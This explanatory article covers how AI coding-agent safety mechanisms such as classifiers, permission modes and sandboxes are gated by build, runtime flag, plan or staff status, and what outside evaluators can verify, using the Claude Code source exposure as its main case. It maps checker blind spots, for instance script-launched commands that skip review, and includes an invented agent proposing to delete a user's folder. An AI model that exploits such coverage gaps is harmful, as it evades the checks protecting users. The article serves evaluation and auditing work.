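# Feature-flagged and internal-only safety mechanisms in AI products, and what outsiders can verify

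## What it means to gate a safety mechanism

An AI product, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, consists of a trained model and the software around it. Its safety mechanisms are the parts of that software meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a classifier that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, a permission check, a sandbox, or a monitor. A mechanism is gated when it is present or active only for some builds, modes, accounts, customers, or staff. Two people can therefore use the same product at the same time and have different protections, even though their screens look alike.

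Gating creates extra work for outside evaluators, the academics, auditors, government institutes, journalists and customers who test a product but aren't employed by its developer. They have an account, a copy of whatever the developer ships, and the developer's statements. The best documented case is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that uses a model to write code and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code in March 2026.

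### The model and the product around it

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot delete a file by itself. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model's proposal becomes an action. The model's reply contains a structured request, such as a command to run. The surrounding program parses the request, checks it against the current permissions, carries it out if it passes, and returns the output to the model, which then proposes the next step. Liu and colleagues argue that because the checks run in separate code, an attacker who has manipulated the model still cannot use it to override them. This separation helps only while the checks are switched on.

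Several kinds of mechanism sit outside the model, and Claude Code has an example of each:

- A permission prompt holds an action until a person approves it. In its original default mode, Claude Code prompts before it runs commands or changes files.
- A permission rule settles the matter in advance. A customer can deny all shell commands, and no narrower rule that allows one of them will override the denial.
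- A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs, such as the network or files elsewhere on the machine.
- An input probe scans material on its way to the model. Claude Code's probe looks for planted instructions in web pages and files, and attaches a warning when it finds something suspicious.
- An action classifier examines what the model proposes to do and blocks what it labels dangerous. In Claude Code this is a second model.
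- A monitor flags sessions for later review, as Anthropic's safety pipeline does.

A test of the model alone leaves all of this out. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, make the general point that deployed systems are rarely a single model, so a benchmark score for the model gives a limited view of the system. Outsiders can underestimate or overestimate a product's safety. A model that proposes dangerous commands may be part of a product that blocks most of them, but the product's reputation for blocking them may depend on a mechanism that half its customers do not have.

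### Flags, modes and tiers

A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of software on or off without anyone rewriting it. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) gives the example of a team replacing an algorithm in a town-planning game. The team keeps both the old and new versions in the program, and a setting determines which one runs. The team first turns on the new version for colleagues, whom the program recognizes by a cookie in their browsers, then for a random 1% of users, and finally for everyone. A team could use the same technique to control who gets a command checker.

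What an outsider can find depends on when the program reads the flag. Hammant (2019), in *some thoughts on toggles*, distinguishes flags that affect what goes into the shipped file from flags that ship with it.

A build-time flag takes effect when the developer compiles or packages the program. For example, a programmer using Bun, a toolkit for JavaScript programs, can write code that runs only if the flag DEBUG is on. When Bun packages the program, it replaces the flag check with true or false, and if the result is false, it removes the code that can no longer run. Expo's *tree shaking* gives an example in which a file containing only disabled code ends up empty. Expo removes such code from production builds but not from development builds, so two programs built from the same source can contain different code. Someone who has only the shipped file cannot find the disabled code, because it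 has been removed.

With a runtime flag, the code ships to everyone and the program looks up the setting while it runs, often from the developer's server. GrowthBook's *Feature flagging for AI models*, a sales document that is clear on mechanics, describes how the software assigns users to settings. It turns each user's identifier into a number by a fixed formula and sorts users into buckets by that number, so the same account always gets the same result. Rules can also select accounts by attribute, starting with employees, then beta testers, then a subscription tier or a country. If the developer disables the flag, the program uses a built-in default value. None of this requires a new version of the program, so a file that a researcher has examined can later behave differently.

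Permission modes and customer tiers do the same job, though they aren't called flags. A permission mode decides which actions need a person's approval. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, while in auto mode the classifier reviews actions instead. Access to auto mode has depended on the customer's plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a preview for the Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow, and Anthropic added the Pro plan in the week of May 18, 2026. In August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans but remained opt-in for Enterprise customers and those using the API or a cloud provider. Later versions start in auto mode on every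 plan, except in organizations configured for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, where sessions start in Manual. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers.

Developers usually gate a safety mechanism for practical reasons. A staged release lets them catch a fault while it affects few people. Gating can also limit the drawbacks of a classifier, which adds cost and delay to every action it examines and blocks some harmless work. Whether secrecy is also a good reason is disputed. Hodgson puts the life of a release flag at a week or two, but a flag that reserves a feature for paying customers may stay for years.

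### One product, three users

Tern is an invented coding agent. Customers install the program on their own computers, and the model runs on the company's servers. Tern has a command checker, a small classifier that reads each command the model proposes and blocks the ones it labels dangerous. The company has put three gates on this checker.

Many commands only launch a script, which is a file of further commands. The checker has an add-on, the script reader, that opens the file and passes its contents to the checker. A build-time flag enables the script reader only in the internal build, which the company's own staff use. In the public build, commands that launch a script skip the checker.

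The checker itself is in both builds, behind a runtime flag. The flag is on for staff, for every account on the Business plan, and for one in ten accounts on the cheaper Personal plan. The checker works only in Tern's hands-off mode. In ask-first mode, a person approves each command instead.

Now a staff member, a Business customer and a researcher with a Personal account all switch to hands-off mode and give the model the same task. The researcher's account is among the nine in ten without the checker. In each session, the model proposes to delete the user's project folder, once with a direct command and once by running a script that deletes it.

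| | Staff member | Business customer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | internal | public | public |
| Command checker | present, on | present, on | present, off |
| Script reader | present, on | absent | absent |
| Direct deletion | blocked | blocked | runs |
| Deletion by script | blocked | runs | runs |

All three could give an honest account of Tern, and no two accounts would agree.

### Four questions in order

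An outside evaluator of Tern, or of any product like it, has to answer four questions:

1. Is the mechanism present?
2. Is it active, and for whom?
3. What does it examine?
4. How often is it right?

The order matters because it is easy to take a yes to one question for a yes to the next.

Suppose the researcher finds the command checker's code in the public build and writes that Tern checks commands before it runs them. Her claim is false for her own account, and the code shows only that the checker is present. Finding code is weak evidence that anyone runs it, since Hodgson describes release flags as a way to ship unfinished and untested code that may never go live. She could also make the opposite mistake if she finds no script reader in the public build and concludes that the company has none, when its staff use one every day. A mechanism that runs on the developer's server may leave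 no trace in the shipped file.

The Business customer makes a different mistake. He watches Tern block the direct deletion and tells his colleagues that Tern blocks deletions. The checker is active for him, but he doesn't know which commands reach it, and the script goes through. Real products also let some actions bypass their checkers by design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that file reads and searches skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo through version control. Shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project go to the classifier unless one of the user's own narrow rules already allows them.

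What a mechanism can examine also depends on how much information it receives about each action. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the output of its tools before the classifier runs, leaving the user's messages and the bare action. This is meant to keep a persuasive justification, or an instruction planted in a web page, from swaying the verdict. The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

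Even a mechanism that is present, active and applied to the right actions can be wrong. Tern's checker might examine an unusually worded deletion and still allow it. One blocked command in a demonstration shows that the checker can block, but not how often it does. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) describes extreme cases, in which some deployed checks never fire and others fire constantly. A check that always returns the same verdict gives no information about the particular case, and to an outsider, a check that never fires looks the same as one that is switched off.

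### Miss rate, false alarm rate and coverage

Measuring how often a mechanism is right takes more than one number. Suppose the Business customer runs 100 commands through Tern, 20 of them dangerous and 80 harmless.

Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that the mechanism examines. Five of the 20 dangerous commands launch scripts and bypass the checker, so it examines the other 15, for a coverage of 75%.

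The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the mechanism lets through. For a checker, it makes sense to count only the dangerous actions it examined. Tern's checker examines 15 and allows 3, a miss rate of 20%.

The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that the mechanism blocks. The 80 harmless commands include 30 that launch scripts and skip the checker. The checker examines the other 50 and blocks 2, so its false alarm rate is 4% for the harmless commands it examines.

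The miss rate and the false alarm rate trade off against each other. If the company makes the checker stricter, it might miss 1 dangerous command instead of 3, but block 10 harmless ones instead of 2. A developer that quotes only one rate leaves out how much worse the other became.

Coverage is the number most easily forgotten. The customer's machine runs the 3 dangerous commands that the checker missed and also the 5 that it never examined, 8 in all. The share of dangerous commands that run is

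1 − coverage × (1 − miss rate) = 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.40,

which is twice the miss rate. On the internal build the script reader brings coverage to 20 in 20, and if the checker does as well on scripts as on direct commands, 4 of the 20 run. On the researcher's account coverage is zero and all 20 run. The company could publish a miss rate of 20%, measured with care on its own staff's build, and the figure would be accurate about the checker and badly wrong about two of the three people who use it.

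In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and missed 116, or 11%. Because each command replaced a permission prompt, that miss rate doesn't cover actions that skip the classifier.

A rate is also specific to the configuration tested, which is the full combination of model, version, mode, flags, account type, region and date. If a report omits any of these, nobody can repeat the test or tell whom the result covers. The same announcement from Anthropic compares Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A footnote includes the version numbers and a caveat that OpenAI had released a new version of the relevant mechanism the week before, which could change the results.

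Flags are the hardest item on that list to hold constant, because an evaluator can change them without meaning to. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes features that stop working when a user's settings, such as turning off usage reports, keep Claude Code from fetching its flags. According to Anthropic, an automated run that did not fetch flags could start in auto mode in versions before 2.1.302, while later versions start such a run in Manual. A researcher who turned off usage reports to isolate her test could therefore have changed which safety mechanism she was testing.

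## Reading the shipped program: the Claude Code source of March 2026

An outside evaluator who wants to know whether a mechanism is present usually starts with the file that the developer ships. For a commercial program, that file is hard to read because packaging tools scramble the code before release. The tools also remove any code behind a build-time flag that was off. In March 2026, outsiders could read Claude Code as its programmers had written it, with the flag checks still in place, but they still reached different conclusions about what customers had.

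### How the source became public

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry where developers download and update software. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links a scrambled program back to its original text. Security researcher Chaofan Shou found the map on March 31 and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The file pointed to a zip archive of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Entire Claude Code CLI Source Code* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's count of almost 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic soon withdrew the package, but GitHub users had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, according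 to *Inside Claude Code*.

Anthropic confirmed to Fortune (2026) that a release had included "some internal source code" and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials had leaked. It called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and promised measures to prevent another. Axios described it as the second leak of Claude Code's source in just over a year.

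Anthropic's confirmation makes this source more credible than an anonymous leak. The code is Anthropic's, and it came with a release that customers could install. But Anthropic didn't vouch for any particular copy on GitHub, or for anyone's interpretation of it. The source also shows the program only as it was in March 2026. By November 2026 Anthropic's documentation referred to versions past 2.1.300, which outsiders can't read in the same way unless the company makes the same mistake again.

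Liu and colleagues, who published their analysis two weeks after the exposure, sort their evidence into three tiers. The strongest claims cite a specific file and function in version 2.1.88. Next are claims from Anthropic's documentation, which show what the company intends, though the program may work differently. The weakest are reconstructions, which they infer from patterns in the code or take from other people's analysis, and which they word cautiously. Much of what circulated online in the first days was reconstruction.

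Liu and colleagues set out the limits of even the strongest tier. Source code shows what the programmers built and which flags control it, but not why they built it, which flags are on in production, or how often a piece of code runs. For example, Axios's coverage of the leak reported dozens of flags for capabilities that looked finished but hadn't shipped. One capability it listed, controlling Claude from a phone or another browser, had already reached Claude Code users, which a reader couldn't have learned from the flag alone.

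### Seven permission modes

Claude Code's permission modes are a natural place to look for differences between users. Liu and colleagues found seven modes in the code. Five are in a list the programmers labeled external, meaning users can see them.

| Mode | What happens to a proposed action | Where it appears in the code |
|---|---|---|
| plan | The model writes a plan and waits for approval before carrying it out | external list |
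| default | Most actions wait for approval | external list |
| acceptEdits | File edits and common file commands in the working folder run; other shell commands wait | external list |
| dontAsk | No prompts appear; deny rules still apply | external list |
| bypassPermissions | Most prompts disappear; a few safety-critical checks remain | external list |
| auto | A classifier reviews whatever faster checks have not settled | added only if the flag TRANSCRIPT_CLASSIFIER is on |
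| bubble | A helper agent's request goes to the parent agent's terminal | neither the external list nor the longer list that can include auto |

Liu and colleagues describe bubble mode as "internal-only", meaning internal to the software. They describe no privilege that it gives Anthropic's staff. Claude Code can start subagents, which are helper agents that work on part of a task. A subagent may need approval while the person is looking at the main agent's window, so bubble mode passes the request up to that window. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes a related arrangement in which Claude Code suppresses permission prompts for subagents that run in the background.

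According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's dontAsk mode refuses nearly every action that would otherwise have produced a prompt, so it mainly runs actions that the user approved in advance or that never needed approval. Anthropic recommends it for restricted environments. Liu and colleagues, however, put it near the permissive end of the range, between auto and bypassPermissions, and summarize it as having no prompts while deny rules still apply, which suggests that nearly everything runs. The documentation covers later versions, so the mode may have changed since March. If it didn't, Liu and colleagues ranked a strict mode among the permissive ones, even though they were careful readers and had the whole source.

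A setting can also exist in the code and have no effect. According to *Harness Engineering*, a subagent's definition can specify its permission mode. Definitions come from several places, starting with those built into the program and ending with an organization's managed policy, and later ones override earlier ones. Anthropic says that in auto mode, Claude Code ignores the permission mode in the definition and sends the subagent's actions through the same checks as the main agent's. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that whoever writes the definition controls how closely Claude Code checks the subagent.

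The tools the model can use also depend on who is running the program. Liu and colleagues counted up to 54 built-in tools, 19 of which are always included. The other 35 depend on feature flags, settings on the user's machine, and whether the user works for Anthropic. The model may have three tools in the simplest setup and more than 40 in a full internal build. These differences change what the safety mechanisms have to handle, so a coverage figure from the internal build might not apply to the public one.

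### What the build-time flags change

The TRANSCRIPT_CLASSIFIER flag controls a menu entry, and Liu and colleagues report that a build with the flag off also leaves out the whole auto-mode classifier. The removal depends on how the programmers wrote the check, because the packaging tool can only evaluate a flag that appears directly in a condition. The programmers therefore put the instruction that loads the gated code inside the condition too.

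This explains Liu and colleagues' remark that "different build targets may produce functionally different applications". A build target is the kind of program a build is meant to produce, such as one for customers or one for staff. Two people could both be running Claude Code 2.1.88 while only one of them has the classifier on their machine.

The word "may" is needed in that remark because Liu and colleagues had the source but not the flag values Anthropic used for each build. The source shows what happens when a flag is on or off, so they could establish that the classifier was removable, but not whose copies Anthropic had removed it from.

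Some flags with no obvious connection to safety may still affect it. HISTORY_SNIP, for instance, controls a step that trims old parts of a long conversation before the program calls the model. According to Anthropic's later documentation, when a user tells Claude not to push code, the classifier treats this as a limit and rereads it from the conversation at every check. If the program has condensed the conversation and dropped that message, the limit can be lost, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee. The documentation doesn't mention HISTORY_SNIP, and the program condenses conversations in several ways. Still, an evaluator who searched the source only for words like "permission" and "classifier" would have missed all the flags that govern how the program shortens a conversation.

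When the auto-mode classifier is in the build, staff and customers can still get different versions of its instructions. Liu and colleagues found that the classifier loads a base prompt and then a template describing what to permit, with one template for customers and another for Anthropic's staff. The program chooses the template by checking the type of user. A separate setting can force it to use the customer template, which would let an employee see how the product behaves for customers.

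Liu and colleagues don't say how the two templates differ. The staff version might be stricter, because Anthropic's engineers work near valuable secrets. It might be looser, or it might just list the company's own servers and repositories. Such a list would be ordinary, because according to Anthropic's customer documentation, the classifier treats most things outside the current project as external until someone lists them as trusted. If Anthropic filled in such a list for its staff, it would have a separate template without having a better classifier.

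### The disputed staff-only layer

In the days after the exposure, bloggers and forum users claimed that Anthropic's staff had a safety layer that customers lacked. They based this on a shell-command classifier, a model that assesses whether a command is safe to run. Readers of the public source reported that it contained only a stub in the classifier's place, with functions that always indicate the classifier is disabled. Some concluded that staff had a check that took a command's purpose into account, while customers had only fixed rules and pattern matching.

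The stub is believable because a build-time flag would be expected to leave one behind, and Liu and colleagues also found a shell classifier that works only when the BASH_CLASSIFIER flag is on. But their account of what the classifier does conflicts with the popular one.

When the flag is on and the model proposes a shell command that needs approval, the program waits, up to a time limit, for a classification it has already started. If the classifier returns a high-confidence result in time, the program approves the command without prompting the user. Otherwise the user gets the usual prompt.

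On this path the classifier cannot block a command. A customer without it has to approve the command manually. A staff member who has it is asked only when the classifier is slow or unsure, so if the classifier confidently approves a command it shouldn't, the command would go through without the check a customer would have had. The main benefit to staff is fewer interruptions.

That benefit may still be related to safety. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many people click through them without much thought. If a classifier handled the routine commands, people might read the remaining prompts more carefully, and a good classifier could easily judge commands better than a bored person. Anthropic later made a similar case for auto mode and backed it with test results, but nobody has published such results for the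 shell classifier.

The full classifier may also have been able to block commands in some situations, as well as approve them. According to one reader's account, the stub's functions take descriptions of commands to allow, deny or ask about. Liu and colleagues also describe a separate path for sessions in which one agent coordinates several others. There, the program tries a classifier, the rules and the user's own scripts before it asks a person. If the exposed source held only the stub, though, outsiders have read only the code that calls the classifier. Their descriptions of how well it interprets commands would then be reconstructions, the weakest of Liu and colleagues' three tiers.

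The other half of the claim, that customers had nothing comparable, was already out of date. Anthropic had released auto mode to Team customers on March 24, a week before the exposure. Auto mode also uses a model to judge actions, and unlike the shell classifier on the path above, it can block them. Team customers who had switched it on therefore had the kind of check that the blog posts described as reserved for staff. The claim was closer to the truth for Pro customers, who could not get auto mode until May.

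Readers also disagreed about which flag controlled the shell classifier. One account said it was TRANSCRIPT_CLASSIFIER, the flag that Liu and colleagues connect with auto mode. This may have added to the confusion, because anyone who saw the stub and thought that one flag controlled both classifiers could reasonably infer that customers had neither.

The public build of version 2.1.88 apparently lacked a shell classifier that an internal build could include, and the classifier's best documented effect was to reduce the number of prompts its users saw. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the popular one, and customers without the classifier still had other protections. Liu and colleagues count seven layers in Claude Code's permission system, including deny rules, each mode's limits, an optional sandbox for shell commands, and not restoring old approvals when a user resumes a session.

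Readers of the source also reported that the internal build gave the main model stricter instructions about reporting its work honestly. They said these instructions told it to run tests and check the output before calling a task complete, and not to hedge results it had confirmed. These accounts are only leads, because outsiders have no internal build to compare them with. The staff template that Liu and colleagues found instructs the classifier, not the main model.

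Even if the accounts are right, an instruction has less force than a permission check. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) makes this distinction for organizations that use the product. Standards written in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that the model reads, record what the organization intends, whereas managed settings control what the program does. Stricter honesty instructions might well make the model's reports more accurate, but they would not stop a dangerous command.

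It is also unclear whether Anthropic was testing these instructions on staff before giving them to everyone, as in a normal staged release like the one in Hodgson's example. A programmer might have noted such a plan in a comment beside the flag, but Liu and colleagues report no such comment about the staff template. Even a comment would show only what was planned when it was written, so an evaluator would have to check what customers received later to find out whether the wider release happened.

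### Auto mode from preview to default

For auto mode, that later record exists. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026), the release notes for versions 2.1.83 to 2.1.85, presents it as a research preview, and Anthropic's announcement from the same week explains how Team customers could turn it on. The source of version 2.1.88 leaves auto off the external list, so a person who had only the list would conclude that customers didn't have it. The source and the release notes are consistent because the external list is fixed and the program adds auto to the available modes when the flag is on. Since customers were already using the mode, the flag must have been on in their builds, assuming those builds handled it as version 2.1.88 does.

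The source showed how auto mode could be switched on, but not whether it had been. A page of public release notes could show that it had. The developer's announcements may therefore be better evidence than its code of who has a mechanism.

Anthropic's pages trace the rest of the release:

| Date in 2026 | Claude Code version | Availability of auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | 2.1.83 to 2.1.85 | Research preview on the Team plan |
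| May 18–22 | 2.1.143 to 2.1.149 | Pro plan added |
| June 1–5 | 2.1.158 | Opt-in on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex and Microsoft Foundry |
| July 10 | not stated | Generally available to all users |
| August 14 | 2.1.228 or later; 2.1.233 on Windows | Starting mode for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team |
| By November | 2.1.283 or later | Starting mode on every plan and provider, with exceptions |

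At first auto mode was off by default. Users had to start the program with a special option and then switch modes, and in the desktop app an administrator had to enable it. On the cloud services, Anthropic still required users to opt in through a setting on their own machine.

The August change moved many people on the affected plans, but not all, into auto mode without any action on their part. According to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), users who had chosen a default mode kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, and organization-managed defaults did not change. Two colleagues on the same plan and version could therefore start in different modes on August 15.

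Anthropic's staff were ahead of customers in using auto mode, and the company said so openly. When it announced the August change, Anthropic said that auto mode was also the default for all internal use of Claude Code. A month earlier, two people from the Claude Code team had told the software developer Simon Willison that "almost every single person" at the company used it. Neither statement includes the date staff began using it. Together they show that staff and customers had different default settings in the summer of 2026, though customers on every plan could already choose auto mode.

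Auto mode became the starting mode for the remaining customers with version 2.1.283, according to Anthropic's documentation. An Enterprise customer on the previous version would normally start in Manual mode, while a colleague who had updated would start in auto. Claude Code does not offer auto mode with older models such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and it offers the mode with fewer models on the cloud services than on Anthropic's own service. If auto mode isn't available, the session starts in Manual. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* sensibly tells organizations to begin by asking which permission mode is the default for each group of users, and who may change it.

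Anthropic now uses the name "auto mode" in products other than Claude Code. On October 22, it said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The test results in that announcement cover only Claude Code, so customers can't assume that they apply to auto mode in other Claude apps.

Anthropic has also changed the classifier by adding to the list of actions it blocks by default. Since version 2.1.257, for example, the list has included reading credentials that belong to the host machine rather than to the user's task. These additions aren't in the March source, but customers no longer need a leak to see the rules, because Claude Code now has a command that prints the full lists. Anthropic doesn't present this output as a view of the staff template, so it's still unclear how the two templates differ.

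### Agents with published source

Outsiders got the source of one version of Claude Code by accident, but some developers publish their agents' source deliberately. OpenAI does this for Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, and Google does it for Gemini CLI, its own terminal agent. An evaluator can read the current code of either program and look through its history to see when a check changed. The evaluator can also build the program from the published source and compare the result with the file the developer ships, which would help reveal differences introduced at build time.

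Published source code makes it easier to check whether a mechanism is present, and sometimes whether it is on by default. Liu and colleagues compared Claude Code with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people reach through messaging channels. A prospective customer can learn from public material that OpenClaw includes a sandbox but leaves it off by default. OpenClaw's security documentation also warns that the product doesn't support isolating hostile users who share an installation.

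Where a mechanism runs also affects how much outsiders can establish from the source code. Liu and colleagues describe two open-source coding agents, SWE-Agent and OpenHands, that run inside Docker containers, which separate them from the rest of the computer. Another, Aider, relies on the version-control program Git so that users can undo its changes. Containers and Git both run on the user's machine, so a user can test them without the developer's help. Liu and colleagues also note that Codex CLI has sandbox modes and approval policies for shell commands. An evaluator can inspect the local parts of these in the same way.

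When a check relies on a hosted model, the published program contains only the code that sends the request and acts on the answer. The model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can replace it without changing the published source. The Claude Code leak, for example, included the instructions for auto mode's classifier but not the model that follows them. Later versions of Claude Code may leave even less to read, because Anthropic says that in many sessions the program now asks the company's server to review an action instead of sending its own classifier request.

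## Gates on the server and on the account

Even the full source of Claude Code can't show what the program does for a particular customer, because some of its settings come from Anthropic's server and depend on the account.

### How a runtime flag reaches a session

Claude Code gets its runtime flags from Anthropic through GrowthBook's flagging software. The flags' names begin with "tengu_", after the project's internal codename, according to Trevor, in *Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code*, a blog post from the day of the exposure. A flag reaches a session in five steps:

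1. The program starts and identifies the user's account.
2. It requests flag values from Anthropic's service, which can choose them by account, organization or test group.
3. It stores the values on the user's machine.
4. When it reaches a gated feature, it looks up the stored value. If it has none, it uses a default written into the code.
5. The feature runs or stays off.

Nothing on the screen has to change at any point.

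Because the program stores flag values, a change that Anthropic makes may take effect only at a later lookup. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight*, a reading of the leaked source, describes two functions for looking up a flag. Both return the stored value even if it is out of date, and one also starts a refresh in the background.

Anthropic documents a related delay in the first session after an install or upgrade. A flagged feature can be missing, and the session can start in Manual mode on a plan that normally starts in auto. The program fetches the flags during that session, so the next one behaves normally. Researchers often test on a fresh installation to keep earlier runs from affecting the result, so with Claude Code they could see first-session behavior in every test.

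Flags may also change during a session. According to *Harness Engineering*, when Claude Code starts a subagent, it copies the main agent's context in a way that keeps changed flags from invalidating cached work. This precaution would hardly be necessary if flag values stayed fixed.

At least two of the flags concern auto mode. Trevor lists tengu_transcript_classifier, which controls whether the classifier is active, and tengu_auto_mode_config, which sets auto mode to enabled, opt-in or disabled. A customer would need both tengu_transcript_classifier and the build-time flag TRANSCRIPT_CLASSIFIER on to have the classifier. Trevor took the names from a community catalogue, but Anthropic documents the same kind of control. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers or reject the mode for a particular account. Once a session receives either response, auto mode stays off until the session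 ends.

A user could notice that auto mode had disappeared, because the status bar shows the current mode. A change in how the classifier judges commands would be much harder to spot. Trevor argues that Anthropic can change what Claude Code treats as dangerous, for one user or one organization, without notifying anyone. The source supports the claim that Anthropic can do this, but not that it has. A reader who runs more than ten scheduled Claude Code agents commented that the classifier's sensitivity had shifted between versions, though the reader's own configuration hadn't changed. The new versions could have caused the shift without any flag.

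Trevor also treats the program's hourly check for "managed settings" as part of Anthropic's remote control. When a new setting looks dangerous, the program shows a dialog and exits if the user rejects the change. But Anthropic's documentation defines managed settings as those that a customer's own administrator deploys, so when an employee loses auto mode this way, their employer may have turned it off. Recent versions of Claude Code make this easier to recognize by displaying "auto mode disabled by settings" when an administrator turns auto mode off during a session.

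### Why the flag counts differ

Published counts of Claude Code's runtime flags range from about 25 to more than 500. The lower figure comes from the community catalogue that Trevor cites, which covers the flags its contributors had identified. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* reports references to more than 500 flags with the tengu_ prefix but doesn't explain its counting method. The prefix is the project's codename, so it may also appear in names that aren't flags, which a simple text search would include.

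The same article counts 89 build-time flags, and at least 291 places in 143 files where the code checks whether the user works for Anthropic. Those figures can't be added together, since the code may check one condition in many places. The article's details also call for some caution, because its sample code includes subscription tiers called "plus" and "basic", which don't match the plan names in Anthropic's documentation. The number of runtime flags is best treated as unknown.

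The exact number of flags would reveal little about safety. The article singles out runtime flags for groups of cooperating agents, scheduled runs, memory, shared storage and a background service. An evaluator needs to know which flags affect a safety mechanism and their values for the account under test.

### What a customer can check

Customers can check auto mode in their own sessions. The status bar shows the mode, and the /status command shows whether Anthropic's server is set to review the session's actions.

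Anthropic also documents a more direct check for customers who want to confirm which model the classifier uses. The user starts a session in auto mode with a debug log, asks Claude to fetch a web page with curl, and searches the log for "classifier_request_started". If that line appears, the program on the user's machine sent the command to a classifier, and the line includes the model's name. If the line is missing and /status lists the server as enabled, the server is set to review the command instead. If the line is missing and /status lists the server as disabled, the test hasn't reached the classifier, perhaps because one of the user's own rules had already allowed the command.

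On direct connections, Anthropic is moving reviews to its server in stages ("as Anthropic rolls it out"), so two accounts can give different results. One customer's actions may go to the server while another's go to a classifier that Claude Code calls itself. A user can keep this constant by setting CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER to 0, which makes Claude Code send its own classifier requests.

If the server replies that it doesn't review the session, Claude Code goes back to its own classifier requests. If the server should have reviewed an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. A company proxy that cuts responses short could therefore cause a run of blocked actions that no classifier had judged dangerous. Anyone counting blocks to measure how strict the classifier is would need to read the denial messages too.

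An organization can keep a fuller record. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code can export permission decisions, mode changes and model refusals through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for logs, with an identifier that links each event to the prompt that caused it. These logs cover only the organization's own accounts, so they can't show what another customer received.

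Any such record also needs a date. David Soldani checked his handbook against Anthropic's documentation in August 2026 and again on November 12. In between, Anthropic added 41 pages and removed 29, leaving 203. Soldani labels claims "UNVERIFIED" when they can only be checked on a running installation, which would be a good habit for anyone writing about runtime flags.

### One model with several safeguard levels

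Developers announce some gates publicly, saying that different customers get different protections. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both used the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Anthropic did this again on September 1 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with them, describes them as two configurations with identical weights, the numbers produced by training. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos 5.1 relaxes for vetted customers.

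The cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Anything that looks related to cybersecurity goes to a second model, whose output, combined with the probe's, determines whether to block the conversation. Because the probe needs those activations, it has to run on the servers that host the model, where people reading Claude Code's source can't inspect it.

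The system card and Anthropic's verification programs produce several levels of access. This is how they stood in September:

| Customer | Access |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Fable 5.1, which will look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs |
| Vetted life scientists | Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards |
| Vetted security professionals | Opus 5 with looser cyber safeguards; Mythos 5.1 to follow |
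| Claude Enterprise customers | Claude Security, a code-scanning product that runs on Mythos 5.1 |

eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) adds that Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain organizations in the United States. Location can therefore matter as well as profession. An Enterprise customer might also use the same weights in two products, and have Fable 5.1 refuse to examine a compiled program while Claude Security scans the company's source code.

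The names can mislead too. The system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one passage and more permissive ones in others. The first description fits the version Anthropic ran with safeguards off in its cyber tests, and the second fits the product that vetted customers use.

OpenAI has also divided access to GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's September launch announcement, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through a program called Daybreak.

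An outsider with an ordinary account can confirm part of this by sending a request and seeing it refused, but the refusal doesn't show what the same model would do for an approved customer. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. The company has no obvious reason to invent this, since it leads people to ask what the public could get if the safeguards failed.

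### Fallback to another model

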